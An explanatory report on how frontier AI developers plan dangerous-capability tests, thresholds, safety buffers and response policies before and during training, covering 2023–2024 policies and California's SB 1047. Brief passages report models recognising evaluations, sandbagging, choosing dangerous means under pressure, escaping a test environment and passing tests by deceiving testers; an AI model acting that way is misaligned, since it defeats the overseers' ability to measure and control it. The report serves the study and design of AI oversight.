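# Test plans, response policies and periodic evaluation in the development of advanced AI models

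## What must be decided before training begins

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of this testing has happened shortly before a model's public release. A developer can also decide before training starts which dangers to test for, how often to test, and what to do if a test or an accident reveals a problem. The debate over such planning mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

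A test plan is written before training and states what the developer will test a model for, when, how and by whom, and what decision follows from each result. It usually includes the evaluation schedule, which sets when the tests are repeated. A response policy states who does what, and how fast, when a test result crosses a set threshold or an incident occurs. Many companies also publish a safety framework, a general policy on how they test for and handle severe risks from all their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve such companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

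### How a model is made

Development begins with collecting and cleaning data. Pretraining follows, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, images or other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

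Next, the developer refines the model for use. An important part of this work is the reinforcement learning (RL) run, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and receives a reward for success. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine before training ends. A checkpoint from pretraining may first need brief extra training, because at that stage the model only continues the text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions.

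The developer then joins the model to other software, such as filters, a chat window or tools for browsing the web. The company may use the resulting system internally well before releasing it to the public, if it releases it at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that develops it. After public release, developers keep training models and connecting them to new tools, so a system can become more capable than the version that passed its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed that since January 2025 gains had come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from letting models compute for longer while answering. A plan that stopped at the end of pretraining would miss much of this improvement.

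### Thresholds, schedules and an invented case

Most plans center on a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk: securing the model's weights, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, and limiting who has access.

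Developers cannot directly observe when a model crosses a capability threshold, because they have only test scores taken at intervals and the model keeps improving between tests. They therefore set an alert threshold, a lower test score that triggers closer study before the model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. It must be larger than any gain the model could make before the next test, whether from more training or from users finding better ways to prompt it.

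Developers can set the interval between evaluations by time, by the model's growth, or by both. The South Korean internet company Naver, for example, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. To measure growth, many developers use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half the computation to reach the same result, the computation in a run that uses it counts double.

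Suppose a company plans a model with eight times the effective compute of its last one. Its test plan covers one danger, attacks on computer networks, and sets the capability threshold at breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Security specialists build 100 practice tasks and judge that a model at the threshold would solve about 70. The old model solved 30, and earlier models never gained more than 15 tasks when effective compute doubled. The company sets the alert threshold at 50 tasks, which leaves a buffer of 20. It plans to test the new model when its training run matches the old model's effective compute, at each doubling after that, every two weeks during RL runs, and before any employee uses the model for daily work.

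At the second doubling, the checkpoint solves 54 tasks, which triggers the response policy. The head of testing has one day to inform a named executive. Training stops, and only a dozen engineers keep access to the weights while outside specialists spend two weeks studying the model more closely. If they conclude that it is still below the threshold, training resumes with tests twice as often. If they conclude that it has reached the threshold, training stays halted until stronger security and monitoring are working. The policy would also apply, even without a test score, if the model escaped from its test environment.

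The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The figure of 70 is an expert guess, and the figure of 15 comes from a few earlier models, which the new model may not resemble.

### Capability, behavior and safeguards

The hypothetical company ran only one kind of test. A capability test measures what a model can do. A behavior test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, which researchers call its propensity. A safeguard test checks whether the protections hold when someone tries to get around them.

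Capability testing depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made by prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, even if a determined attacker could extract that knowledge. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, therefore undertook to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and to treat any single result as a lower bound. That caution seems right, given that Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judged that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability and that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after deployment. A high score on a well-built test is thus fairly strong evidence of danger, but a low score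 is much weaker evidence of safety.

Behavior needs separate tests because it does not simply follow from ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses simulated tasks to put models under pressure and score their tendency to resort to dangerous means. This tendency was largely independent of general capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of that year, scored 79.0% for this tendency under pressure, and models did worse when the names of the available tools gave no hint of danger. Asking a model how it would behave is not enough either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the widespread practice of putting written questions to the underlying language model. Agents act through software tools with little supervision, and testers learn more about them by giving them work to do.

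Some models can also recognize tests. According to Casper and colleagues, when the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. This problem matters most for behavior tests, but a model can also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is called sandbagging and which researchers have seen in experiments.

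Safeguard tests need a different version of the model, the one users will get, with its refusals and filters switched on. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Skilled attackers are a harder test than a fixed list of questions. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI products. Good results on these tests don't show that a stolen model would be safe, because someone who steals the weights can remove most of these protections.

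### The case for deciding early

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives theft as one of the main reasons for looking beyond the moment of release. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars or children's toys because their main risk falls on the buyer. A developer can end the misuse that came with public use by withdrawing the model, but once the weights exist, they remain worth stealing even if training stops that day. Security therefore has to be in place before the dangerous ability appears, which requires a forecast of when it might.

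Use inside the company raises a similar problem of timing. Stix and colleagues expected companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, above all for AI research, where the systems give the developer a lead over its rivals. Employees could misuse such a system, or the system could pursue unintended goals while it has access to the company's code. Testing just before public release is too late to guard against either danger. METR asked developers not to rely on release testing alone and, at a minimum, to test before widespread internal use as well.

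The cost of development is another reason to set the rules before training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and at the recent growth rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that has just spent that much and has a competitor close behind has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. If it wrote down beforehand that it would pause once the model solved 50 tasks, someone would have to argue openly for breaking that rule. Ordinary risk management follows the same order. In the standards that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes as its model, an organization sets its objectives and its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes particular risks.

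This protection is modest because a company can change a rule it wrote itself. Casper and colleagues noted that some AI companies had recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or when new regulations took effect.

A more practical reason to plan tests early is that they take time to prepare. A serious test of biological risk needs biologists to write and check the tasks. An uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help, also needs participants and a control group. This preparation can take months, and pretraining may be over by then. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and somebody must build a harder benchmark. A developer that starts this work only when a checkpoint looks worrying will have to pause for a long time or continue with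 only partial knowledge of the model's risks.

Finally, training and testing can themselves do harm. To find out whether a model can help with weapons development, evaluators may have to prompt it to perform some of the steps. An agent that can reach the open internet during training or testing can damage other people's systems, as happened in several incidents in 2026. A test plan therefore has to specify the conditions under which the test is safe to run, including what the agent can access and who can shut it down.

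### The objection that nobody can test for the unknown

A serious objection to deciding these matters before training is that nobody can specify good tests for abilities that no model has yet shown. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way in which a system may fail. A plan fixed too early might direct effort at the wrong danger, give false assurance about the rest, and impose unnecessary burdens. Anthropic made a version of this argument in an earlier edition of its own policy, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It saw possible dangers in certain abilities but no clear threshold, and it acknowledged that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It chose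 to keep studying these abilities and to set the thresholds in a later version.

The usual reply is that a plan can be revised under stated rules. All twelve frameworks that METR compared had provisions for updating. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, went further and specified when it would add tests. It lacked a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities when it wrote its policy, so it promised to add them once its models exceeded 50% on a public programming benchmark. If the tests were not ready by then, Magic would halt further development until they were. A developer can make this kind of promise before it knows what the tests will contain.

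Much of a plan is also independent of the unknown ability. A company can decide in advance who may stop a run, how many days a closer study may take, and how well it must guard the weights. The objection applies most to the choice of test tasks and the exact level of a threshold. Even these can be revised, but it matters when the revision happens and who approves it. Replacing an outdated test with a harder one before a run begins improves the plan. But raising the alert threshold from 50 to 60 the day after a model scores 54 defeats the threshold's purpose, unless someone with no stake in the launch has seen new evidence and agreed.

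## Calls for plans before training, 2023 and 2024

In early 2023, the few existing tests for severe dangers took place close to a model's release. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether the models could spread to other computers and keep running there. Over the next two years, researchers, governments and California's legislature asked developers to plan and test before and during training as well.

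### Studying weaker models first

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the procedure. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and with similarly serious political disruption. They wanted both capability tests and behavior tests, and called the latter alignment evaluations. They argued that the first line of defense was to avoid training a model with both the ability and the tendency to cause such harm.

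In their procedure, the developer tests weaker models before a frontier training run, including its earlier models and the small experimental ones it builds on the way to the new one. It then studies how the results change as models grow and tries to forecast how the planned model will score. For instance, if a series of small models finds steadily more software flaws as computing power increases, the developer can extend the trend to the planned model's size. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment. Once the run begins, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. Shevlane and colleagues did not say how long the intervals should be, and companies proposed the first numbers later that year.

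If a result is worrying enough, the developer should delay a scheduled run or pause one already under way. It can then study why the problem arose, or change the data, the training tasks or the model's design. If it still doubts that it can train a safe model at the planned size, it can train a smaller one. Shevlane and colleagues warned that any change should address the cause of the problem and not merely improve the test score. They also expected that, in a mature system of oversight, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

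They advised developers to make a pause affordable by having other useful projects ready to run on the idle chips and by avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model will be released. Both precautions have to be in place before the training run begins.

The forecasts are the weakest part of the proposal. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and others get worse with size before they improve, so a trend drawn from small models can miss them. Researchers can also overlook an ability that a model already has. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. The tests during training partly make up for failed forecasts, although they too depend on how well researchers elicit the model's abilities.

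Shevlane and colleagues identified another problem with their own recommendation. If developers repeatedly abandon models that fail the tests, they may gradually favor training methods whose models pass by deceiving the testers. Keeping some tests private makes it harder to train a model to pass them but does not remove this selection pressure.

### What specialists agreed on

Specialists widely supported assessing risk before training. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and nonprofit organizations, and 51 answered between April 26 and May 8, 2023. Respondents rated up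 to 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Statement about what developers should do | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Have and practice an emergency response plan | 96.1% | 70.6% | 2.0% |
| Assess risks before training powerful models | 94.1% | 78.4% | 5.9% |
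| Pause development if tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% | 3.9% |
| Increase the computing power of the largest runs only gradually | 80.4% | 39.2% | 3.9% |
| Register large training runs with a government | 78.4% | 37.3% | 9.8% |

Only three respondents opposed a risk assessment before training. Support was lower for statements that proposed limiting the size of a training run or involving a government. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for pausing was 1.4 among employees of AI companies and 1.9 among other respondents, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

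These figures show agreement within a fairly close circle of experts. Seven of the respondents who agreed to be named had coauthored *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and two of the survey's authors had also worked on it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they already knew, and suspected that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. A respondent could support "a risk assessment" without accepting any particular test, deadline or cost, and the statements did not specify whether companies should adopt the practices immediately or only as they approached AGI.

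Schuett and colleagues found that leading developers already carried out extensive risk assessments before deployment, but the researchers could find no public information about any assessment before training. Almost every survey respondent supported emergency response plans, but the researchers could find no public statements about them.

### The British list of practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on October 27, 2023, five days before it opened an international AI Safety Summit. The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the document was meant to help readers judge those policies. It collected practices from companies, universities and nonprofits under nine headings. The government described it as a potential menu and did not require companies to adopt any of it.

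The document divided evaluation into stages. Before training, a developer would test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous abilities grow with model size, much as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. It would then test the new model at checkpoints specified in advance, during both pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of selected data), and could pause or adjust the run in response to the results. It would test the model more extensively before release and regularly afterward, especially after a major update.

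The advice on responses went further than the 2023 paper's. Companies would define "risk thresholds", meaning assessment results that trigger particular actions. They would base these on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Companies would also set alert thresholds, which the document called buffer thresholds. For each threshold they would commit beforehand to certain safeguards and proceed only if those were in place. They would then reassess the remaining risk, because safeguards chosen in advance might prove too weak.

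Companies would also prepare to pause. For a model already in use, they would warn customers that access might be reduced and plan how to limit the disruption. The document recommended periodic dry runs of withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. It suggested deciding who must approve this, what kinds of misuse would justify it and how quickly it should happen. These steps make up most of a response policy, but the advice on drills concerned misuse of models already available to the public. The document gave much less detail about who would stop a training run and how.

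The government wanted thresholds clear enough for outsiders to check, but it thought nobody could yet define a set of observations that would reliably detect every identified risk. It therefore recommended that companies also consider expert forecasts, unexpected findings and information from other developers. That is sensible, but it leaves room for judgment just when a company may want to continue. As a partial remedy, the government recommended that companies make named individuals accountable for key decisions and have the board approve the policy.

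Companies would also give governments information early. Before training, a company would describe the planned model, its data, the maximum computing power and where the computing would take place. It would supply evidence from smaller models, its evaluation plans and the dangerous abilities it expected. It would also have to justify why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk. At each later checkpoint, the company would report the results and whether it had expected any dangerous ability that emerged. This would let officials judge the company's forecasts, which they could not do if they learned about a model only at its release.

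### The Seoul commitments and disclosure before a run

In May 2024, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a page in a database of AI laws and policies, covers risk assessment at every stage of a model's life. Companies must assess a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", also before they train it and while training is under way. Risk assessment before training thus became part of a joint promise by major developers. The words "as appropriate" apply only to training, so signatories had to assess risk before every deployment but could decide for themselves when an assessment before or during training was appropriate.

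The commitments were voluntary, and earlier promises gave reason to doubt that companies would keep them. At the 2023 summit, four major developers had agreed to allow testing of their systems before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and a coauthor of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, welcomed the Seoul agreement as an important step but told Tech Monitor (2024) that regulation would have to accompany it.

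Another clause committed the companies to telling the public how they carried out their promises. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They would then share fuller information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Belfield (2025) combined this clause with the first in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* and asked what a company should disclose before a frontier run starts.

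He proposed eight items. A company would give the expected start and end dates, the computing power it would use, and a description of the pretraining data, including how much of it was biological sequences. It would predict the model's capability and whether this would approach a risk threshold, and explain how it would monitor capabilities and risks during the run. It would disclose its security measures and the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing clusters. Finally, it would identify the internal and external groups responsible for testing and state the resources and number of weeks each would have.

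Several of these items can be checked against one another. The capability a company predicts should bear some relation to the computing power, data and training time it plans to use, so a prediction that does not fit those figures would raise questions. Advance notice would also let government testing institutes reserve staff for the weeks when the model will be ready. After release, outsiders could check whether the testers had received the time the company promised.

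Belfield expected companies to object to the burden and to the loss of secrets. On the burden, he pointed out that a company planning such an expensive run already has all this information. The objection about secrets is harder to answer, because dates and computing power can reveal a company's costs and likely release schedule to rivals, and a detailed account of security can help an attacker. He suggested that a company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and give the details only to its government. He saw less need for secrecy about testers, because companies usually name them after training.

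For five of the eight items, though, Belfield concluded only that the benefits and drawbacks of publication must be weighed. This leaves open who would weigh them, though under a voluntary agreement it would normally be the company. The list also has no separate item for how the company plans to respond to a bad result. The item on monitoring comes closest, since the Seoul signatories had promised to continue development only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. A government could therefore receive all eight items and still not know who would stop a training run.

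### California's SB 1047

While the Seoul companies were making voluntary promises, California was considering a bill that would require a plan before training. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In late August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

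The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or models made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the computing thresholds, and the cost limits would rise with inflation.

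The bill targeted "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, acting with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer was not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere.

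Before starting the initial training of a covered model, the developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed them. The protocol also had to include a procedure for changing it, which the developer would have had to follow to relax its rules during training.

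The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. It had to publish a copy, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and send the same version to the state attorney general, who could demand the full text. After any material change, it had 30 days to publish an updated copy. These duties closed much of the gap left by "as appropriate" in the Seoul text, because the protocol had a fixed deadline and the attorney general could read all of it.

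The protocol had to identify a testing procedure to evaluate whether the model, or a version derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to explain how its tests accounted for later changes, such as fine-tuning, new tools or the removal of safeguards. It also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to make such changes to a model, or to create another covered model, in a way that could lead to critical harm.

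The bill's duties before training did not set a test interval or a score at which to stop. A developer could have met the wording with a procedure that it applied only after training, if that amounted to reasonable care. The next decision point came before any use of the model beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it or deploy it internally for other purposes.

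Before training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of every copy and derived version under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a shutdown. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the model.

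The legislature let each company set its own conditions for a shutdown. It did not specify a test result that would require one, or require companies to rehearse one. A company could have set a very high threshold for stopping, but it would have had to write that threshold down before the training run and show it to the attorney general, who could compare it with what the company later did.

From 2026, the bill would require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general, within 72 hours according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights and a critical failure of the controls on a model, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the civil penalties at up to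 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

### The arguments over the bill and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would turn commitments by large AI companies into law, as quoted in ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This described the bill's core reasonably well, since the Seoul signatories had already promised to assess risks and to stop development under certain conditions. The bill added an official who could enforce such promises. Supporters saw the dispute over access to models after the 2023 summit as evidence that enforcement was necessary.

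Some opponents accepted the bill's aim but wanted the federal government to set the rules for frontier models. OpenAI made this argument in a letter to Wiener, saying that different state laws would slow companies down and that the risks concerned national security. Others worried that the bill would harm open-source AI, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to use. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on models that someone else might switch off. The final text largely resolved this concern, because the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Her wider objection, that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, was harder to dismiss because the bill did require developers to consider later modifications by others.

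In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to concentrate on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes and to give them more freedom in choosing precautions. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were best and that a fixed set of rules could become outdated. After the legislature amended the bill in August, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Relying on liability has a weakness, since a company may be unable to pay for a disaster on the scale the bill described. But the final bill met part of Anthropic's concern by letting each company write and revise its own protocol.

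In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. As a result, he argued, it would impose strict standards even on basic uses of a large model. He wanted regulation to rest on more empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

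The point about small models is a fair criticism of the bill's coverage, but it is less clear what a rule that applies before training could have used instead of size and cost. No one can measure a model's capabilities at that stage, and a developer knows mainly its budget, its data and the results of earlier models. The state could have added a second test based on those results, but that would have caused more disputes about which companies the law covered.

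The objection about settings has a more direct answer. Shevlane and colleagues had argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in an apparently low-risk use. A thief who copies the weights can also use the model in ways the developer never intended. California returned to the subject in 2025 with a narrower law, SB 53.

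## Evaluation at fixed increases in compute, 2023 and 2024

Shevlane and colleagues had asked only for tests at regular intervals, and SB 1047 left the timing to each developer. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their tests to a set multiple of growth in effective compute, such as 4x. METR noted that all three had released detailed policies before the Seoul commitments. The companies have since revised these policies, but the arithmetic behind the first schedules applies to any test interval.

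### The three schedules

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy grouped models into AI safety levels, each with stricter security and release conditions than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and promised to watch for signs of level 3. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

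Anthropic committed to running these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also run them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and software tools that make a model more capable without new pretraining. It aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning the tests should trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern.

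The buffer was needed because a developer that intends to stop just short of a threshold can overshoot it. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes, and testing a half-trained model takes effort. A serious test may also take a long time, because the model first needs fine-tuning. For higher safety levels, Anthropic thought it might have to test at every doubling of compute or enlarge the buffer.

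In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough", a term it did not define. OpenAI set no calendar interval for tests. A dedicated team would send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board, but monthly tests appear only in an invented scenario at the end of the document.

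OpenAI also gave no numerical buffer and relied on forecasts instead. If it expected a model to reach "high" risk, the second-highest of its four levels, it would have stronger security in place by the time the model got there. In one of its scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting and now project that a planned model will reach the top level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts that model's development until it has sufficient safeguards. This method gives the company time to prepare only if its forecast is roughly right.

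Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the longest compute interval. The company was aiming to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design the tests so that a model would trigger them before coming within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold. Google DeepMind expected to have the framework working by early 2025.

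| Policy | Compute interval | Calendar interval | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x (a target) |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None for tests; monthly reports | No number; forecasts instead |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x (a target) | 3 months of fine-tuning (a target) | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

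### Measuring effective compute

A developer can count the computing operations in a training run, but it has to estimate effective compute. Suppose it has trained a series of models with its old method and plotted how their prediction errors fall as computing power rises. It then trains a new model with a better method, using 3 units of computing power. If the new model's error matches what the plot shows for an old-method model trained with 12 units, its effective compute is 12 units. If the last tested model also used 3 units, but with the old method, effective compute has quadrupled, and the developer must run a new test under a 4x rule.

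In 2023 Anthropic gave cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, as an example of a metric it could track this way. Google DeepMind described a similar metric that combined model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and estimated that a sixfold increase in this metric would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

A model might improve greatly in one dangerous field, such as programming, while its average prediction error over all kinds of text barely changes. In the second edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic therefore planned to measure effective compute on data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A "4x" interval is thus an estimate, and two companies could measure the same model differently.

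### Why the buffer must be larger than the interval

Let T be the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability threshold. With a buffer of B, the alarm should go off at T/B. In the worst case, a developer tests a model just below that point, so the alarm stays silent. If the developer tests again after effective compute has grown by a factor of g, the model will be at almost g × T/B. The buffer B must therefore be larger than g to keep the model below T.

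Testing also takes time, and the model may keep growing in the meantime. If it grows by a factor of d before the developer can act on the results, the buffer must be larger than g × d. Anthropic's figures of 4x and 6x left room for growth by a factor of 1.5, and the company gave this as its reason for making the buffer larger than the interval. Google DeepMind's minimum buffer was the same size as its interval, so in the worst case its next test would begin just as the model reached the threshold, unless its tests happened to give warning earlier than required.

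Suppose a training run lasts 100 days at constant speed, with unchanged algorithms, and ends at 8 times the compute of the last tested model. It reaches 2x that compute on day 25, 4x on day 50 and 6x on day 75. Suppose also that the last tested model was just below the alert threshold and that the buffer is 6x, so the new model crosses the capability threshold on day 75. The table applies each company's compute interval to this run and adds a final test on day 100.

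| Interval | Days on which the developer tests | Time from first test to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 25, 50 and 100 | 50 days |
| 4x | 50 and 100 | 25 days |
| 6x | 75 and 100 | None |

A month of testing that began on day 50 would end on day 80, five days after the crossing. A developer using the 4x interval would have to test faster or pause the run. An additional test every three months would also come too late, around day 90. Even with the 2x interval, the second half of the run would have no test until the last day, because each doubling takes as many days as all the training before it.

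The calculation also assumes that a developer can translate a buffer measured in compute into a test score. Anthropic planned to test the ability to act autonomously with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks would count as a warning. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative figure to create the buffer, but the policy contains no calculation showing that a model at 50% would still need six times as much compute to reach the dangerous level.

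Anthropic planned for the possibility that the buffer was the wrong size. If closer study showed that an alarm had come much too early, the company would build new tests before training continued. If a model had already passed the next safety level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and later revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often.

### How the intervals translate into months

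Between one generation of models and the next, how long a compute interval lasts depends on the pace of the whole field. If the computing power of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as productive each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. It then takes 12 × ln(m) / ln(15) months to grow by a factor of m, or about 3 months for a doubling, 6 for a quadrupling and 8 for a sixfold increase.

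Both growth rates are rough assumptions. The cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so fivefold growth in computing power would require each dollar to buy about 40% more computation every year. The figure for algorithms is less certain, because it depends on estimating how an old method would have performed at a scale where nobody used it. If computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold, effective compute would grow only eightfold a year, doubling every 4 months and quadrupling every 8.

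At the faster pace, a company that tested every three months would test about once per doubling, so between training runs Anthropic's calendar interval was stricter than its compute interval. The compute interval mattered most during a large run, when a model's effective compute can quadruple in weeks.

### When a test fails to detect the danger

The buffer calculation assumes that a test always detects when a model has reached the alert threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests can miss this.

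They place all danger on a single scale, y, and arrange the tests along it by severity. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. An AI system whose true level is y_t fails every test above that level, so the tests never produce a false alarm. Below y_t, they may or may not detect what the system can do. The evaluators take the highest level that they detect, ŷ, as their estimate of the danger. The probability that they detect nothing above a given level ŷ is

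F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the probability that the tests have missed a crossing of the danger threshold y* simplifies to exp(−k × (y_t − y*)). Once an AI system is one unit past the threshold, this probability is 14% for tests with a sensitivity of 2 and 61% for tests with a sensitivity of 0.5.

In the main example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit in each period. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the average delay is 0.5 periods for the more sensitive set and 1.5 for the weaker one. The weaker tests miss the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases.

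The result changes if the evaluators have built few tests for the most severe dangers. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the better set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set about 40%. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Bova and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration.

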